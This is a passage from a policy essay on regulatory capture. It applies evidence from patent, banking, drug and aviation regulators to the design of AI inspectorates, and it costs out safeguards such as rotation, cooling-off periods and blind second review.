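The clearest evidence of leniency comes from patent examiners. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched more than a million US patent applications with the examiners who decided them and the firms, mostly law firms acting for inventors, that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. They also granted 6.2% to 11% more to other firms in the same postal district, which they might also have wanted to join. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Patents granted to future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a sign of lower quality.

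These findings conflict less than they seem to. An SEC lawyer argues against the future employer's side in open court, where others can see and be impressed by toughness. A patent examiner decides alone on an application filed by the future employer, and few outsiders read the reasons. An inspector who judges a firm's machine learning file at a desk is in a position closer to the patent examiner's.

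The temptation to please a possible future employer is larger in machine learning, since a developer may offer many times an inspector's salary. However, engineers who are good at finding faults can also work for hundreds of companies that their inspectorate does not oversee, so they have less reason to please the ones it does. Specialists in the most advanced models have only a handful of possible employers in their field, and the AI Office supervises them all.

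An ordinary inspectorate could not detect leniency of this size in its own records. Suppose inspectors report a major fault in 40% of inspections, but in only 34% of inspections of firms that later hire them. Telling these rates apart reliably would take about 1,000 inspections in each group, and the inspectorate in the earlier example carries out 120 a year. This supports an argument from Stanford Law School that the risk of bias justifies safeguards even without proof, because outsiders cannot check highly technical decisions themselves.

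### Dependence on the firm's information

A firm can mislead an inspector without making a false statement. It can overwhelm the inspector with complex material or, as von Knebel also describes, hand over only part of the evidence. Suppose the maker of the X-ray program tests it at ten hospitals, where its accuracy ranges from 80% to 95% and averages 88%. If the firm submits only the three best results, all of them true, the reported average rises to 94%. An inspector should therefore ask for a complete log of test runs, which would include the other seven results.

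Firms also supply ideas about what a good test is. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how large technology companies promote standards that mirror their own internal practices, knowing that competitors with fewer resources will struggle to comply. An inspectorate with no view of its own on how to test a language model will probably adopt the method of whichever developer explains its approach best. Developers may well have the best method available, but they have little reason to publicise what it misses.

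Machine learning at first makes inspectors more dependent on the firms they examine, because the firm holds the data, the model and the people who understand them. It also makes that dependence easier to reduce, because an engineer can copy a model and run it on cases the firm has never seen, whereas an inspector cannot rebuild a drug factory to see whether it works. The exceptions are the largest models, which run only on the developer's servers, and any tool that the authority buys from a company it supervises.

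### A shared outlook

James Kwak, a law professor, wrote a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book on "cultural capture", meaning influence that involves no reward. Kwak argued that regulators listen more readily to people they know, people of higher status and people they see as part of their own group. Inspectors of machine learning systems are exposed to all three kinds of influence. They may have studied with the developers' staff and may admire the same researchers. They may also attend the same conferences, where patients whom a program assessed wrongly and borrowers whom a model refused are seldom present.

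Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also hear mostly from one side. According to ProMarket, they deal constantly with lawyers who defend companies and almost never with those who sue companies for investors, so they repeatedly hear the defence lawyers' scepticism about such lawsuits.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence AI policy in the United States. Fifteen named agenda-setting, nine information management, and seven cultural capture through status. These are opinions about lawmaking, and nobody seems to have done comparable interviews with inspectors.

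The best-known inside account of capture comes from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Staff interviewed for his team's 2009 report described a search for consensus that watered down findings, a fear of contradicting superiors, and deference to banks by examiners who relied on them for information. One said they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring experts who would speak up, and encouraging them to do so.

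Hiring outspoken people was not enough. In 2012 the New York Fed fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner who said that superiors had pressed her to change a critical finding about Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed denied that this was why it fired her, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without ruling on the disputed facts.

Beim's evidence is what people said about their own workplace. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses something closer to an experiment. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state examiners have taken turns inspecting many American banks every 12 or 18 months. A fixed schedule sets the turns, so neither group gets the weaker banks. Both rate the same banks by the same rules on a scale from 1 (sound) to 5.

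From 1996 to 2010, federal examiners lowered bank ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who also reversed some of the downgrades at their next examination. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most discretion. In states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and more were unable to repay the government money they had received in the crisis, though leniency may not have been the cause.

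The researchers found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs in banks. Local unemployment explained the leniency best, and a shortage of money and skilled staff explained some of it. An examiner who worries that a downgrade will cut lending in a town with high unemployment is not corrupt, and by Carpenter and Moss's test may not be captured, but any bank failures that result are just as costly. Under the AI Act, a national authority that inspects one of its country's largest employers will face the same pressure, especially if it has only one engineer.

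A close working relationship can also affect a single decision. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* concerns a drug for Alzheimer's disease that the FDA approved in 2021 because it reduced plaques in the brain. FDA officials had earlier told an advisory committee that they would not rely on that evidence, and they seem to have planned this change with the manufacturer, Biogen. The article treats capture as only part of the explanation. Patients' groups had also pressed hard for approval.

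### Checks left to the firm

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work. For the Boeing 737 MAX, this included parts of the review of MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. One faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA staff did not learn of the change or did not understand what it meant. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

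In September 2020 the House transportation committee found the FAA's oversight grossly insufficient. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA perceived undue pressure. Von Knebel also blames the FAA's dependence on fees from manufacturers. But most of the FAA's money comes from general revenue and taxes on air travel, so the crashes are better evidence about delegation than about funding. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and prohibited companies from interfering with them.

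A manufacturer that retrains its model can create the same problem as Boeing did when it changed MCAS, by deciding that the new version is close enough to the approved one to need no new review. The FDA's advance approval of planned changes relies on firms to make this judgment honestly, as does a notified body that reads the firm's own test report. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP for years without detecting its fraud. But a regulator can check software far more quickly than an aircraft, since comparing the digital fingerprints of the approved and deployed versions exposes an undeclared change in minutes.

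### What safeguards cost

**Cooling-off periods.** US law bars senior federal officials paid above a threshold from contacting their former agency on business matters for one year. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) used payroll records of 22 million federal employees and found that staff in 35 agencies, including the SEC, clustered just below the threshold. In those agencies, 31% of staff responded to the rule, giving up an average of about $11,000 a year to stay outside it. A rule that applies only above a certain salary is therefore easy to avoid, and a better one would depend on which firms a person had inspected.

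Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that abolishing the post-employment restriction would raise recruitment by 0.1% and leniency by 1.3%. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), which summarises an earlier version of the study, reports that doubling the restriction would reduce leniency by 2% and recruitment by 0.14%. These estimates suggest that the restriction deters very few recruits, but they come from a model of the whole federal workforce. Machine learning engineers have better outside offers than most officials, so the restriction would probably deter more of them. Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of people who entered bank regulation in 1988 were still there after three years, compared with 64% of those who entered in 2008, and that the most educated left soonest.

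When inspectors are banned from working for industry after they leave, the scope of the ban matters more than its length. Cochrane (2014) quotes the rule for bank examiners, who may not take a job or a consulting fee from a bank they supervised for a year. They can still join any other bank. An industry-wide ban would bar AI specialists from most jobs in their field for a year, and few people would accept that without pay. Bans also have gaps. BMJ Group's *Practice highlights “critical loophole” in the revolving door* (2024) describes how the FDA told departing staff that they could still work for companies "behind the scenes".

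An authority can pay departing specialists to wait before they join a firm it regulates. Of the 19 specialists in the earlier example, about three leave each year. If half of those who leave go to regulated firms and the authority pays each for six months at €100,000 a year, the annual cost is about €71,000, less than one engineer's salary.

Rotating inspectors between firms limits the friendships they form with staff there, but each newcomer has to learn the firm's systems. If inspectors work at half speed for their first six months, each move loses three months of work. For work that needs 15 full-time-equivalent inspectors, the total loss grows as postings get shorter.

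| Time with each firm | Capacity lost | FTE needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 20 |
| 2 years | 12.5% | 17.1 |
| 3 years | 8.3% | 16.4 |
| 5 years | 5% | 15.8 |

Three years is a reasonable default rotation period, because shortening it to one would take nearly four more people. The authority can also move the two members of a pair in different years, so that one always knows the firm. Rotation between authorities can backfire if one of them is more lenient. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became softer when American banks switched from joint inspections by federal and state examiners to alternating ones. Banks also seemed to tidy their books as a federal examination approached, so an inspectorate should not announce when a new team will take over.

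Limits on hiring from industry can exclude many qualified candidates, because the people who know an industry best have usually worked in it. If 30 of the 50 suitable candidates for a post have recently worked for a regulated firm, a ban on hiring them leaves 20. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. promised to close the revolving door between industry and government, but in July 2025 his department chose a drug company executive, George Tidmarsh, to run the FDA's drug centre, as Bloomberg Law's *RFK Jr. Taps Drug Chief From Revolving Door He Vowed to Close* (2025) reported.

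Keeping recruits away from their former employer's files for two years restricts an inspectorate much less than a full ban on hiring from industry. An inspectorate with 120 firms loses under 1% of each recruit's possible cases, although one that supervises eight developers loses an eighth. The evidence for a full ban is also weak. *Rethinking revolving door research* warns that hires from industry can bring an industry-friendly mindset, but deHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not.

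**Disclosure.** An inspectorate can publish its staff's previous employers and their meetings with firms at little cost. Inspectors should also record why they changed a draft finding after hearing from the firm. Von Knebel points to Peru's communications and energy regulators, which publish every comment they receive on a draft rule with their reason for accepting or rejecting it. But De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that officials and firms can trade leniency for jobs without agreeing to do so, by observing what happened to others. In those cases, there is no agreement for disclosure to reveal.

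**Second review.** The law already requires a supervisor to review patent examiners' decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann call this mostly a "rubber stamp". Supervisors are busy with their own cases, their managers judge them on the unit's output, and examiners can submit many decisions at once at the end of a reporting period. A useful second reviewer gets a randomly chosen file without the first inspector's conclusion and has no output target. Twelve such reviews a year at 40 hours each would take 0.4 FTE.

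A regulator can also review an inspector's files from the past year whenever that inspector joins a regulated firm. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires credit rating agencies to do a similar review when an analyst goes to work for a company that the analyst helped to rate. With one or two such departures a year, the reviews would take an inspectorate less than a tenth of a full-time post, and knowing that their files would be reviewed might deter inspectors from doing favours for firms.

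Test data from hospitals the firm has never worked with reduce the inspectorate's reliance on the firm's own evidence, and a technical unit needs such data anyway. For funding, Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees for auditors of advanced AI. Without fees, the FDA's device programme would have lost 40% of its 2023 funding, and the remaining reviewers would have had to trust firms' files more. It is safer to keep the fees but charge each firm by its size, pool the money, and let the regulator spend it on checks after products are sold.

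For the inspectorate in the example, the main staffing costs add up as follows.

| Safeguard | Yearly cost in FTE |
|---|---|
| Rotation every three years | 1.4 |
| Paid six-month cooling-off | 0.7 |
| Blind second review of 12 files | 0.4 |
| Look-back at leavers' files | 0.1 |
| Total | 2.6 |

That is about a sixth of the team's capacity. An authority that cannot spare that much should keep the two kinds of review, which together take half an FTE and catch leniency whatever its cause. It can then rotate inspectors only at the firms that matter most, and leave them in place longer where a new inspector needs more than six months to become useful. If good candidates start to refuse posts because of the cooling-off rule, the authority should first narrow the rule to firms the person inspected, and only then consider shortening the period.

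### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some proposals for overseeing the most advanced AI would station evaluators inside the companies that build it, with access to unreleased models. The evaluators could examine a model during training, when faults are easier to correct. Similarly, the New York Fed had examiners stationed at the largest banks, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts resident inspectors at operating power plants for at most seven years at a time.

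Beim's findings suggest that such a scheme would risk capture. Evaluators would eat lunch with the people whose work they judge, depend on them for explanations, and see salaries several times their own. If the company also chose and paid the evaluators, they would be in much the same position as the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. If they were there only at the company's invitation, they would have to consider before each critical report whether it would let them back in.

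The authority should therefore employ the evaluators itself, fund them from a levy on all developers, and have a legal right of access so that it does not depend on developers' goodwill. The European Commission already has such a right for individual model evaluations, though not for a permanent presence. If the authority supervised five developers and placed two evaluators at each, it could replace one of each pair every year, so that everyone stays for two years and nobody starts without an experienced partner. By the estimate above, this would use an eighth of the ten evaluators' capacity.

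On-site evaluators should collect evidence and run tests, while colleagues who have never worked at the company decide what the results mean. These colleagues could also repeat some of the tests without seeing the first results. When evaluators leave, a paid one-year wait before they join the developer they examined would still leave them free to work for the other four developers.

The authority should count the concerns that each evaluator raises. If a pair of evaluators raises 20 in its first year and two in its second, the company may have fixed its problems, or the evaluators may have grown used to them. A newcomer who replaces one of the pair won't be used to them yet, so if that person raises 15 concerns in the first few months, the authority should review what the pair let pass.
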